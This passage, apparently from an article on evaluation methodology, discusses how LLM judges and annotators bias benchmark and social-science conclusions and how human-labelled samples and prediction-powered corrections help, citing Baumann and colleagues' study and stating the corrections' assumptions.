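The standard method wrongly treated this consistency as accuracy. Across 42 combinations of model, prompt and test set, it always underestimated the judge's total error rate. Its 95% intervals for the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted never contained the value calculated from human labels. Zhang and Martinez added the correlation to the method, and on the balanced test set the new intervals contained the right value 90% of the time. But they were about twelve times as wide, and the revised method still fails when the judge is no more likely to accept right answers than wrong ones.

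Human labels helped more. Where the judge was better than chance, labels for 10% of the items cut the average error in the estimated share of correct answers from 12.2 percentage points to 2.7. Zhang and Martinez chose those items so that the sample had the same share of correct answers as the full dataset, and a simple random sample would have helped somewhat less. The human labels did not help the method identify which of the remaining answers were correct.

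### How well corrections work in practice

The largest test of these corrections comes from social science. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 models redo 37 annotation tasks and used the models' labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos in the UK contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. A conclusion counted as wrong if the model's labels showed a statistically significant difference and the human labels didn't, if the human labels showed one and the model's didn't, or if the two showed significant differences in opposite directions.

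The models led to wrong conclusions in 31% to 50% of cases, with equal weight given to hypotheses with and without a real difference. GPT-4o, which had the lowest rate, found a difference in 26% of the cases where there was none, and missed or reversed 36% of the real ones. Random labels would have led to wrong conclusions 53% of the time, so the smallest models were barely better than random. Accurate labels helped, but on one task a model with an F1 of 0.93 still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Passing the Alternative Annotator Test did not guarantee correct conclusions either.

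Baumann and colleagues then added human labels in several ways:

- **Replacing some of the model's labels with human ones, without a correction,** left the rate of false differences at 30% or more.
- **Using 100 human labels and no model labels** reduced it to about 10%.
- **Confidence-driven inference,** which has people label more of the items that the model is likely to get wrong and then corrects for this, reduced it to about 5% with 100 human labels.
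- **Design-based supervised learning** also reduced it considerably.

However, the corrected methods missed real differences much more often than mixing the labels without a correction, by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels and no model labels, about 20% of conclusions were wrong, a lower error rate on average than any method that used the model's labels. In theory, a well-chosen weight should make a corrected estimate at least as precise as human labels alone, but that guarantee is for large samples, and these results suggest that it may not hold for the samples researchers can usually afford.

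These percentages don't carry over directly to benchmarks, because the hypotheses compared groups of texts rather than AI models, and the language models that annotated the texts are now old. Some conclusions also changed only because a result was close to the significance threshold. But a claim that one model beats another is also a claim about a difference, and the study gives good reason to test such a claim on human labels alone as well as on corrected scores.

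It also shows that a researcher could have produced a false significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses where no difference existed, just by choosing among the study's annotator models and prompts. Benchmark builders should therefore choose the annotator and its prompt before they see how the tested models rank.

### What the corrections assume

The human-labelled items must be a random sample of the benchmark, or a sample with known selection probabilities. Using only items that a filter flagged as suspicious would bias the correction, because the LLM annotator's error rate is much higher on those items than on the rest. Most versions of the correction also assume that the results so far don't influence which items people label next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops a version for rankings that drops this assumption.

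The human-labeled sample must also be new to the language model. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that if researchers use the same data to train a model and to correct its predictions, the model's errors look too small and the confidence intervals are too narrow. The same can happen if a builder has used the sampled items to write the prompt or has included them in it as worked examples.

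People have to label the sample without seeing the annotator's labels. Otherwise they would tend to agree with those labels and miss some of the errors that the correction has to measure. If reviewers saw the labels and approved half of the invalid ones, the corrected scores would average 90.5% for A and 95% for B, so B would still rank first despite being the worse model.

Human mistakes matter even without anchoring, because the correction moves every score towards the human labels, whether or not they are right. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) proposes a second correction inside the first. People label a random sample, and adjudicators then settle the correct labels for a random part of it. This gives an estimate of the human error rate, but the estimate misses any mistakes that the adjudicators make too.

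Finally, the guideline has to be sound. If it leaves out a rule the benchmark needs, people and the LLM annotator may make the same mistakes, and no number of human labels will remove those errors from the scores.
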